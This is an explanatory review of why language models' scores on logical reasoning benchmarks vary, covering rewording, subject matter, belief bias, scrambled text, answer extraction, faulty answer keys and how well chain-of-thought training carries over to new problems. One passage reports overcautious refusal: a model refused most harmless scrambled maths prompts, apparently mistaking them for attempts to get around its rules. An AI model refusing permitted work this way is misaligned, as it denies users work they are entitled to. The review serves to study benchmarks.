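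GPT-5 mini sometimes failed only the original version and sometimes only the reworded one, whereas rewording systematically hurt GPT-5.4 at high effort in the pairs with 2,048 people. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 67% of these pairs. Combined with its accuracies, this means it solved only the original version in about 31% of the pairs and only the reworded version in about 2%. At low effort the two answers agreed more often, in 82.5% of the pairs, but mainly because the model got both versions wrong in about a third of them.

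Jiang and Zhai do not attribute the drop at 2,048 people to length alone, because the way statements were reworded also changed. In the shorter problems for GPT-5.4, the reversed statements all came from the back of the line, but in the longest ones, each statement had an even chance of being reversed, regardless of its position.

The arrangement in the shorter problems also seems easier. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 82.6% of those reworded versions right, but 74.9% when the reversed statements were spread along the line. Jiang and Zhai don't report this comparison for the higher reasoning efforts, so the near-perfect scores may not hold for every way of rewording the problems.

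Wording can also affect whether a model finishes its answer. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B could write up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Its finished answers were 100.0% correct on the original versions and 99.6% correct on the reworded ones. When unfinished answers were counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the original versions and 79.1% on the reworded ones. A dataset with a tight output limit could therefore show a gap between wordings even if the model almost never draws a wrong conclusion. Training on other relation words helped a smaller model but did not make its answers stable.

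### The same formula with and without a subject

Datasets also differ in what their questions are about. In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called ContextHub by expressing the same logical formulas both with meaningless strings and as statements about real subjects. One formula states that if A or B is true, then C is true. The problem adds that C is false and asks about B. The two versions are:

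- **Abstract:** (vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz. Given that ybyz is false, what is the value of caunc?
- **Concrete:** If land has experienced significant uplift or powerful erosion has shaped it, it will have tall, steep mountains. Given that the area has no such mountains, can it be determined whether powerful erosion has shaped the land?

B must be false in both versions, because if it were true, C would be true too. ContextHub has 256 formulas at four levels of difficulty, and higher levels require more steps. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote the concrete versions, and five people checked samples.

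The next table shows F1 scores for deductive problems, taken from the 2025 version of *Disentangling Logic*. For each possible answer (true, false or undetermined), F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases with that answer it finds. The scores shown are averages over the three answers. Each concrete score is also the mean over the nine subjects that Hua and colleagues list.

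| Level | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, concrete | Llama 3.1 405B, abstract | Llama 3.1 405B, concrete | Llama 3.1 8B, abstract | Llama 3.1 8B, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 68.3 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 51.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 53.6 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 45.6 | 76.9 | 49.4 | 45.1 | 49.0 |

The two large models did much better on the abstract versions, and the small one did better on the concrete versions. Hua and colleagues concluded that stronger models handle abstract logic better, while smaller ones tend to rely on cues from the context. Scores also varied by subject, with GPT-4o scoring 89.5 on technology and 67.4 on mathematics at level 1.

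The concrete scores look suspicious, however. Llama 3.1 8B scored far below GPT-4o on the abstract problems, but slightly above it on the concrete ones at every level. Something in the concrete questions may be limiting all the models' scores.

The mountain example suggests two possible reasons for the gap between abstract and concrete scores. First, erosion also shapes flat land, so the required answer conflicts with geography, and a model that knows more about the subject may be more likely to reject it. Second, the concrete version changes the question. A careful reader asked whether it "can be determined" if erosion shaped the land would answer "yes", but the correct value of B is "false". The human checkers found that at least 96% of the sampled problems followed their formulas, but a problem can follow its formula and still end with a question that isn't equivalent to the abstract one.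 The gap may therefore overstate the effect of subject matter.

Newer models' scores still depend on the subject. Jiang and Zhai expressed their ordering problems in 31 vocabularies, and one model's accuracy varied by 27 points between them. On the original versions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 87.2% with comparisons such as "taller" and "older", but 79.6% with positions in a line. It scored 87.1% with the invented comparison "more zorbic than". But with two invented directions, "vorpward of" and "morpward of", no model's answers to the two versions agreed much more often than chance, even though the prompt explained how the two words were related.

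### Believable conclusions

Subject matter can also mislead by making a conclusion believable. Consider this argument:

- No dogs are cats.
- No canines are cats.
- Therefore, some dogs are canines.

The argument's premises and conclusion are all true, but it is invalid. The premises separate dogs and canines from cats without connecting dogs to canines. Replacing "canines" with "goldfish" leaves the premises true but makes the conclusion false.

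A valid argument can also have an absurd conclusion. "All canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" together imply that some dogs are cats, as long as canines exist.

People tend to accept or reject an argument based on whether they believe its conclusion, whatever its logic. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the content effect and cites several studies that found it in language models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured it with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like the ones above. The syllogisms cover 64 types, each with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table shows the percentage that two models correctly classified as valid or invalid, zero-shot and with a chain of thought.

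| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, zero-shot (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought (%) | Qwen3-14B, zero-shot (%) | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

The size of the content effect is the average advantage a model gets when belief and logic point the same way. For Qwen2.5-32B without a chain of thought, it is

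½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 35 points.

This model made both errors that people make. It accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected 39% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen3-14B rejected these valid arguments just as often but accepted only 9% of the invalid believable ones, for a content effect of 21 points. A chain of thought reduced the effect to under ten points for Qwen2.5-32B and under two for Qwen3-14B.

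Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between arguments it judged valid and invalid, and between statements it judged true and false. The two differences were similar, and adding the true-false difference to the model's activity could change its judgement of validity. Models in which the two differences were more similar had larger content effects.

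A 2026 task at SemEval, a series of language technology competitions, tested the effect again. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the dataset contains 960 syllogisms, balanced across the same four groups. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect for Qwen3-4B, and better results when the model only translated the arguments into formulas and a logic program checked them.

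The same paper warns that the official score can penalize accurate systems for noise. The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect). If a system got 95% right in each group of 240 syllogisms, its measured content effect would have a standard error of 1.4 points. An effect of that size, entered in percentage points, would reduce its score from 95 to 51.

### Scrambled text and typing errors

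More drastic changes to a text lower the scores of some of the strongest models surprisingly little. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of words, alternated the words of two problems, wrote the text in zigzags across a grid, or inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives. The numbers and answers stayed the same, and the prompt included instructions for undoing any change that needed decoding.

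GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. The five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% on average. They handled changed words fairly well but rearranged characters badly, and two of them scored 0% on some of these versions.

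These failures may not be due to poor mathematical reasoning, because the model first has to reconstruct the problem. Gemini scored 99% on one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% on the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Some models also wrote at great length without reaching an answer, and Golikov and colleagues counted any output that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens as wrong. Ordinary logical reasoning datasets contain nothing like these grids, so the large losses are weak evidence about why scores differ between those datasets. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini are more informative because they show that a model can keep most of its accuracy in a format it has probably rarely encountered.

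Small typing errors can do more damage than these elaborate codes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in a tenth of the words on four datasets covering reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic. Replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. Reasoning had protected the model on the ordering problems, but it did not do so here. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" hardly affected the four smaller models in the main experiment.

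Unlike Golikov and colleagues' codes, typing errors can destroy information. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on the arithmetic problems. If a typing error turns 15 into 16, reasoning cannot recover the original answer, and the two versions of the problem are no longer a matched pair.

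## Prompts, answer formats and wrong answer keys

A score can change even when the question and the model's reasoning stay the same, because accuracy also depends on how researchers ask for an answer, how a program finds it in the model's reply, and which answer the key lists as correct. If two datasets differ in any of these, part of the gap between their scores may have nothing to do with reasoning.

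### From question to score

The ReClor question about keyboarding skills illustrates four points at which errors can enter. Its correct option is B, that anyone who can write essays with a word processor has at least some of these skills.

The prompt can affect a model's score. Bao and colleagues asked models to pick the correct option and return only its letter. This makes replies easy to score, but it stops an older model from working through the premises in writing. A prompt can also misdescribe the task. The April 2023 instructions listed four letters for AR-LSAT's five options.

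Instead of replying "B", a model may repeat the text of option B without its letter, discuss all four options without choosing one, or reach its output limit before answering. It may also reason that B is correct and then write C. Chung and colleagues found that some wrong answers on DivLogicEval did not match the reasoning that preceded them.

A program then has to find the answer in the reply. When replies did not have the requested form, Bao and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns. These can extract the wrong answer. For example, a pattern that takes the first capital letter from A to D would extract A from "Since A reverses the logic, the answer is B".

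Finally, the program compares the letter with the answer key. It also needs a rule for replies in which it found no letter. If a share *u* of the replies is unreadable and the model gets a share *a* of the others right, then

score = (1 − *u*) × *a* if unreadable replies count as wrong,

score = *a* if the program leaves them out.

If 10% of a model's replies are unreadable and 80% of the rest are correct, its score is 72% when unreadable replies count as wrong and 80% when they are excluded. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, warn that test software often mixes timeouts, crashes and unreadable replies with reasoning errors. Their own program records each kind of failure separately.

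Even when a model's answer letter is scored correctly, it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a ProofWriter problem that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both answered correctly. GPT-4o gave a valid proof, while GPT-3.5 used two unsupported statements and one that contradicted the premises. They translated the reasoning of ten models into logical formulas and checked it with a theorem prover. Reasoning models, especially DeepSeek R1, wrote more coherent reasoning than the other models despite similar accuracy. The method still relies on the answer key, because it repeats a translation whenever the prover's result for the conclusion contradicts the key.

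### Replies without a usable answer

Some scores from 2023 are too low to measure reasoning. When Bao and colleagues gave ReClor's 500 validation questions to two small open models, Alpaca-7B scored 0.2%, or one correct answer, and Vicuna-7B scored 9.6%. Naming a letter at random would have scored about 25%, so most of the models' replies probably contained no usable letter.

MERIt and AMR-LE, two fine-tuned models in the same study, avoid the problem by scoring the options instead of writing an answer. They read the passage and question together with one option at a time, and the option with the highest score becomes the answer. This method always produces an answer, and the order of the options cannot affect it. Both models got exactly the same ReClor score before and after Bao and colleagues shuffled the options.

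Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer natural language inference problems with "e" for entailment, "c" for contradiction or "n" for neutral, but it did not do so reliably. They concluded that GPT-4 followed instructions less well on inference problems than on multiple-choice questions. They do not report what share of its replies were unusable, so the effect on its scores is uncertain. On TaxiNLI, GPT-4 scored 75% when people read its answers in the chat window and 60% through the API. Unusable labels could explain this gap if they made up a fifth of the API replies. But on MED, GPT-4 scored higher through the API, so unusable labels cannot explain such differences in general.

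Newer models can also be more accurate on some labels than others. Ni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 203 FOLIO problems, asking it to reason step by step and then write "True", "False" or "Uncertain" on the last line. It got 89% of the true conclusions right, 84% of the uncertain ones and only 44% of the false ones. It may have missed the contradictions, or it may have distinguished "false" from "uncertain" differently from the dataset. Its overall accuracy of 74% is consistent with either explanation.

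### Two scores for GPT-4 on LogiQA 2.0

The two 2023 studies report similar scores on ReClor but not on LogiQA 2.0. Both tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Liu and colleagues call ChatGPT.

| | Liu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 questions | 1,572 (test set) | 1,569 (validation set) |
| Solved example in the prompt | one, at least for GPT-3.5 | none |
| Program that read the replies | OpenAI's Evals | regular expressions |
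| GPT-3.5 on LogiQA 2.0 (%) | 52.37 | 50.94 |
| GPT-4 on LogiQA 2.0 (%) | 72.25 | 52.30 |
| GPT-3.5 on ReClor (%) | 57.38 | 57.02 |
| GPT-4 on ReClor (%) | 87.20 | 87.35 |

Two studies report GPT-4 scores on LogiQA 2.0 that differ by 20 points, about twelve standard errors. GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by 20 points in the first study and by one point in the second. The gap between GPT-4's ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 scores is 15 points in the first study and 35 in the second.

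The validation questions are unlikely to be much harder, since GPT-3.5 scored about the same on both sets. A fault that affected both models equally does not fit the results either, because it would have lowered GPT-3.5's score well below the 51% it got. About 28% of replies would have to be unreadable to lower GPT-4's score from 72% to 52%, and the same share would have lowered GPT-3.5's to 38%. If the answer key were at fault, about 32% of its answers would have to be wrong, and GPT-3.5 would have scored about 41%.

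The cause must therefore have affected GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5, and LogiQA 2.0 much more than ReClor. The missing example is one possible cause. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the options of the original LogiQA and also added an example to the instruction, GPT-4's score rose by almost ten points and GPT-3.5's by two. But an example raised GPT-4's average in GLoRE by only four points, so the missing example probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

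The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues used the one from March 14, 2023, while Bao and colleagues do not give a date for theirs. GPT-4 got 75% on the 97 LogiQA 2.0 questions that people typed into the chat window and scored by hand, so 72% is probably the better estimate of what it could do.

### Examples and instructions

Solved examples do not always improve accuracy. When Chung and colleagues added three solved examples to the prompt for DivLogicEval, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 32.2% to 27.2%, a drop of more than two standard errors. On the same kind of problem written in logical symbols, it fell by only one point. The reasoning model o1-preview gained the most, while the other models gained or lost a little.

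*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 prompts on a related task, finding wrong logical formulas in datasets. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, six of the prompts gave statistically indistinguishable results, even though some included solved examples and others asked for step-by-step reasoning. Prompts did significantly worse if they gave the model a checklist, told it to doubt its judgement or told it to assume that the formula was wrong.

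The answer format can also affect scores. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) cites a comparison that found low consistency between multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

### The order of the options

A model that prefers one position will do better when the correct option is there. Circular scoring removes this advantage. The model answers each four-option question four times, with the options shifted one place each time so that each appears once in every position. It gets credit only if it is right all four times. A model that always answers "A" has an accuracy of about 25% but a circular score of zero.

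Chung and colleagues considered this rule too strict and introduced a partial version. The score for one question is

(*c*/4) × (1 + Σ *p* log₄ *p*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers in the four versions and *p* is the share of the four answers that went to each option. The sum covers all four options, and an option that the model never chose adds zero. The second factor is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it chooses each option once.

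Suppose the first option is correct, and the model chooses it twice and the third and fourth options once each. Then *c* is 2 and the shares are 1/2, 0, 1/4 and 1/4. Since log₄(1/2) = −1/2 and log₄(1/4) = −1,

Σ *p* log₄ *p* = ½ × (−½) + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × (−1) = −¾,

score = (2/4) × (1 − ¾) = 0.125.

The model was right half the time but gets only an eighth of a point under partial scoring and nothing under full circular scoring. Partial scoring still gives some credit for luck. A model that guesses independently each time would average about 8%, because some of its four guesses will often match.

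| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Partial circular (%) | Circular (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ReClor | 57.3 | 45.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-3.5, LogiQA 2.0 | 51.9 | 28.0 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4, DivLogicEval | 32.2 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, DivLogicEval | 32.4 | 18.1 | 8.0 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy differs by 5.4 points between ReClor and LogiQA 2.0, but its circular score differs by 16.2 points, so the scoring rule alone triples the gap. GPT-4 and Gemini have equal accuracy on DivLogicEval, but GPT-4 leads by about four points on both the circular and partial scores. Chung and colleagues seem to have swapped these two scores for GPT-3.5 on DivLogicEval, because they report 16.4% for circular and 6.3% for partial, and a partial score can never be lower than a circular one.

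A model can get a low circular score even if the position of the options doesn't influence it. Many models sometimes change their answer when given an identical prompt, so four chances to fail will lower the score whatever the order. Repeating each question four times with its options in the original order would show how much of the loss comes from this inconsistency.

An outdated answer key may explain an odd result in Bao and colleagues' study. Shuffling LogiQA 2.0's options lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost to the guessing level of 25%. A version of Alpaca fine-tuned on all three datasets fell from 64.1% to 21.6%, although it lost only 5.4 points on ReClor. If the key still contained the letters from before the shuffle, any model would match it about a quarter of the time, however well it reasoned. MERIt and AMR-LE kept their scores, so this explanation requires that they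 were graded with a correct key. It is a conjecture, but it fits the figures better than a sudden loss of reasoning ability on one dataset.

### The answer keys of HELP and MED

Different sets of labels do not explain GPT-4's 43-point gap between the two monotonicity datasets. The Hugging Face copies of HELP (*help nli*) and the crowdsourced part of MED both use the labels "entailment" and "neutral", although the original MED paper calls the second label "non-entailment".

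The prompt for GPT-4 also offered the answer "contradiction", which is never correct in MED or HELP. When Yanaka and colleagues tested models on MED, they counted this answer as non-entailment. Liu and colleagues do not say how they counted it. If they counted it as non-entailment on MED but not on HELP, or if GPT-4 gave it much more often on HELP, it could account for a large part of the gap.

The answer keys also differ in quality. For MED, Yanaka and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each of 15,339 pairs that a program had labeled. All three agreed with the program on only 22% of the pairs, and none did on 24%. The test set draws only on the pairs with full agreement. This makes the key more reliable but probably also makes MED easier, because it removes pairs that people find hard to judge.

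Yanaka and colleagues built HELP as training data and had a program label it without this check. Some labels are plainly wrong, such as the one marking "someone can swim" as entailing "Neither Mary nor John can swim". The first 100 pairs in Hugging Face's copy all involve the word "neither". In 14 of them, the program replaced a whole phrase instead of a single noun, and eight of those are labeled "entailment" although the conclusion does not follow. For instance, "He likes neither football" is labeled as entailing "He likes neither baseball nor football". Other pairs confuse word meanings, such as one that treats "musics" as a kind of punishment. These pairs are not a random sample, so they do not give an error rate for all 36,000.

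Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If GPT-4 judged HELP's pairs as accurately as MED's, the answer key would have to be wrong for 55% of them to produce a score of 46%. The reasoning models' scores of 62% to 64% would require a lower error rate, a little over a third if they judged every pair correctly. People also did worse on HELP in Liu and colleagues' study, averaging 81% compared with 91% on MED.

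### Wrong formulas and wrong labels in FOLIO

FOLIO provides a logical formula for every sentence and a label for every conclusion. Brunello and colleagues checked 275 items from its validation set by hand and found wrong formulas in 117 (42.5%). Of these, 29 broke the rules of logical notation and 88 had the wrong meaning. In one story about a school club, a formula spells Bonnie's name "bonne", which a logic program treats as a different person. Another 12 items had a correct formula but an ambiguous sentence, for example because "either … or" can mean "only one" or "one or both".

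The error rate per sentence is lower, because one wrong formula makes a whole story of about six sentences count as wrong. The 275 items consist of 202 conclusions and 73 stories, or roughly 640 sentences in total. If each faulty item contained exactly one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong.

Brunello and colleagues then tested how well three models translate FOLIO's sentences into logic. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the dataset's formula.

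| Model | Original formulas (%) | Corrected formulas (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 13.1 |

These figures measure translation, not whether a model can judge a conclusion true, false or uncertain. In an ordinary zero-shot test, the model sees only the English sentences, so a wrong formula affects the score only if it led to a wrong label. The gains also do not come from scoring alone, because Brunello and colleagues corrected the list of symbols in the prompt too, which gave the models better instructions in the second test.

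The audit also corrected 17 inference labels. Brunello and colleagues describe these as 8.4% of the entire dataset, but 8.4% is their share of the 202 conclusions, the only items that have labels. Their share of all 275 items is 6.2%. With a sample of this size, the label error rate for FOLIO as a whole could plausibly lie between about 5% and 13%.

Ni and colleagues found possible label errors in only 1.5% of the validation set and 3.8% of the training set, but their method was less likely to find such errors. A theorem prover derived a label from each set of formulas. If that label differed from the answer key, language models repaired the formulas to make the two agree, which can hide an error in the key. Another 19% of the validation problems remained unresolved and went to manual review.

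### How wrong labels limit a perfect model

If 6% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 94%. On FOLIO, where 8.4% of the labels are wrong, it would score 91.6%. A model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key, which might mean that it has memorised them.

Weaker models lose less, because some of their mistakes match the key's mistakes. Suppose a share *w* of the labels is wrong, there are *k* possible answers, and a model with true accuracy *a* spreads its mistakes evenly. Its score is then

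(1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1).

On a dataset with three possible answers per question and 6% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 57.6%, a loss of 2.4 points. A perfect model loses 6 points. Wrong labels therefore lower scores more as models improve, and they can make even a perfect reasoner score lower on a faulty dataset than on a clean one.

GPT-5 Nano scored 96.4% on ProofWriter and 79.1% on FOLIO. If 8.4% of the FOLIO labels in that test were wrong and ProofWriter's computer-generated key had no errors, the model's true accuracy on FOLIO would be about 86%. The gap would shrink from 17 points to 11, so wrong labels could explain a substantial part of it, but less than half.

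### Indirect evidence on ReClor and LogiQA

A high score limits how many errors an answer key can contain. GPT-5 agreed with the key on 99.1% of the LSAT logical reasoning questions in Ku's test, so no more than about 1% of the key's answers can be wrong, unless the model had memorised them. By the same reasoning, QwQ-32B's scores of 93.8% on ReClor and 85.7% on LogiQA 2.0 limit the error rates of those keys to about 6% and 14%. The true rates are probably lower, because QwQ-32B probably made some mistakes of its own.

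Translation from Chinese does not seem to lower scores much on LogiQA 2.0. GPT-4 scored 1.7 points higher on the English version than on the Chinese one, while people averaged 86% in English and 88% in Chinese. Translation may have lowered scores more on the original LogiQA, since the newer edition improved both the translation and the annotation. In Bao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher on LogiQA 2.0 than on LogiQA, and GPT-4 nine points higher. But the newer edition also added questions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to translation alone.

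Liu and colleagues examined GPT-4's first ten errors on LogiQA. They attributed four to faulty logic, three to confusing who or what a statement was about, and three to ambiguity, where GPT-4 chose an acceptable option instead of the best one. They attributed none to a wrong answer key. But if 6% of the labels were wrong, wrong labels would cause only about two of ten such errors, and about one in nine samples of ten errors would include none caused by a wrong label.

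## What training on some problems does for others

Even with a suitable prompt and a correct answer key, a model may do better on one dataset because its training covered similar problems. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-4, but they can train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another. The gains should carry over if training teaches a general rule, but not if it teaches the patterns of one dataset. The result depends heavily on how the test problems differ from the training problems, which can range from using another word for the same relation to covering a different subject.

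### Solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples are the lightest form of training because they leave the model unchanged. For GLoRE, Liu and colleagues drew one, two or five examples at random from the dataset under test. GPT-4's average rose from 66.3% without examples to 70.3% with one, 71.4% with two and 75.8% with five. With five examples, ChatGPT gained eight points, and the open models gained less, with seven points for LLaMA and three for Falcon. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to "statistical adaptation" rather than true reasoning, but they ran no experiment that separates the two.

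The examples may only have shown the models what format to answer in. Without them, LLaMA and Falcon scored about 20% on multiple-choice questions, below what random guessing would score, so many of their replies probably contained no usable answer letter. GPT-4 did not reliably use the required labels on inference problems. A single example, which is enough to show a format, produced about two fifths of GPT-4's total gain.

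Examples can also reveal a dataset's conventions. Five problems from HELP will never include a contradiction, and one from RuleTaker may show that an unprovable statement counts as false. A model that learns these conventions will score higher without reasoning any better. The examples may also have improved the reasoning, though a model can learn little about method from an answer without working.

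Examples from another dataset with the same answer format would help distinguish between these explanations. GLoRE always took its examples from the dataset being tested, so the experiment involved no new distribution.

### Fine-tuning on altered exam questions

Bao and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on sets that included their altered exam questions. The sets were all the same size, and up to half of the questions in a set had shuffled options and a replaced answer. The researchers treated whichever format the model had seen little or none of as the new distribution.

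| Dataset (training questions) | Altered in training | Original (%) | Shuffled (%) | Answer replaced (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor (4,638) | none | 16.8 | 52.8 | 23.6 | 27.2 |
| ReClor | half | 15.4 | 14.0 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| LogiQA (7,376) | none | 11.1 | 34.9 | 28.4 | 22.7 |
| LogiQA | half | 4.3 | 5.4 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| LogiQA 2.0 (12,567) | none | 19.1 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
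| LogiQA 2.0 | half | 35.4 | 21.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that altering many training questions improves scores on all four formats if the training set has more than 10,000 questions, but fails with smaller sets. The table only partly supports this, because the score on shuffled questions did not improve on LogiQA 2.0. The threshold also rests on three datasets that differ in more than size. On ReClor, altering fewer questions worked better, and altering a tenth of them gave a score of 41.4% on the original format.

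The large gains may come from Alpaca learning to look for one answer option, which is a simpler explanation than better reasoning. In the last two columns, "none of the other options is correct" is always the right answer, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. On LogiQA, Alpaca's accuracy on ordinary questions, which don't have that option, fell to 4%. Adding the option to questions where it is wrong would have tested this explanation.

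Training on additional unaltered questions had the opposite effect. When Bao and colleagues trained Alpaca on the unaltered training questions from all three datasets, its score on ReClor rose from 16.8% to 71.0%, but its score on ReClor questions with the answer replaced fell from 23.6% to 13.8%.

Another experiment used the program that restates passages and options in logically equivalent forms. On ReClor questions with both changes, Alpaca scored 27.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding restatements to both the training and test questions raised this to 48.0%, but adding them only to the training questions lowered it to 4.4%.

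### A chain of thought learned from narrow data

Writing out the steps might help a model apply what it has learned to new combinations. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with small language models that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each problem consists of a string of letters and a sequence of operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. In that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The model has to write the string after each step.

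Zhao and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- **Task.** The models scored 100% on combinations of operations from training. When they had seen three of the four possible pairs, they scored 0.01% on the fourth.
- **Length.** Models trained on strings of four letters scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six. They tended to add or remove letters to get back to the trained length. Models trained on a single number of steps also failed on other numbers.
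- **Format.** Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt lowered accuracy, and insertions did the most damage. Changes to the letters and operation names mattered more than changes to the surrounding words.

On the missing pair, which moves the first letter to the end twice, the models always wrote the first step correctly and then almost always gave a wrong answer. In training, that operation had only come before the alphabet shift, and the models apparently applied the alphabet shift as the second step here too, regardless of the prompt. This would explain the score of 0.01%, because the shift gives the right answer only for strings like ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

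The models had therefore learned an approach that worked on all their training problems. Further training with only about 1.5 unseen combinations per 10,000 examples quickly restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that success depends on the training data containing similar patterns. The quick recovery also suggests that the models already had most of the ability needed to solve the problems.

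Some of the other failures are weaker evidence about reasoning. One of the tests used only unseen letters, but a model trained without the letter Q has no information about which letter lies 13 places after it. Deleting a letter from the string can also remove information that the answer depends on.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical bound. If *B* is the largest possible loss on a problem and TV measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), then with high probability

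test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B* × TV + a term that shrinks with more training data.

The formula gives only an upper limit. For problems that never occur in training, TV is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. The formula is then consistent with anything from perfect performance to complete failure, so it does not predict the failures in the experiments.

### Do the results apply to broadly trained models?

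In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with two models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both on the two-step letter problems.

| Steps in the problem | LLaMA3-8B (%) | Qwen3-14B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 (trained) | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Difficulty can't explain the failure on one-step problems, because every two-step problem includes a one-step problem. Fine-tuning seems to have taught both models to write exactly two steps. On new combinations of operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 0.01%.

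These results show that broad earlier training does not protect a model from the effects of narrow fine-tuning, but they do not show that a broadly trained model fails the same way without such fine-tuning.

A different training format gives a much better result. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on similar problems with five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. At every step, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations. The test used longer chains than the training did.

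| Training | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 7 steps (%) | 9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The list of remaining operations probably matters. After six steps of a nine-step problem, the list contains three operations, so the model faces a kind of problem it has practised. When Liang and colleagues removed the list in experiments with seven-step chains, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

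Their theory makes the same point. If a chain has *T* steps, then

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(error at step 1) + … + P(error at step *T*),

so a model that is reliable on each kind of step will also be reliable on new combinations of them. Length still has a cost of its own, however. If errors were equally likely at every step, a model with 99.3% accuracy on three steps would score about 98% on nine (0.993³). The model trained on three-step chains scored 79%.

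Liang and colleagues also left one operation at a time out of the multi-step training problems, so the training data included that operation only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step chains was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that a chain of thought cannot handle new combinations is therefore too general. But both studies used narrow fine-tuning on artificial problems, so neither establishes how well a broadly trained model answers an unfamiliar exam question.

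### Reinforcement learning on the same task in a new form

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model writes itself. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

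If all the answers to a question get the same reward, the model learns nothing from it.

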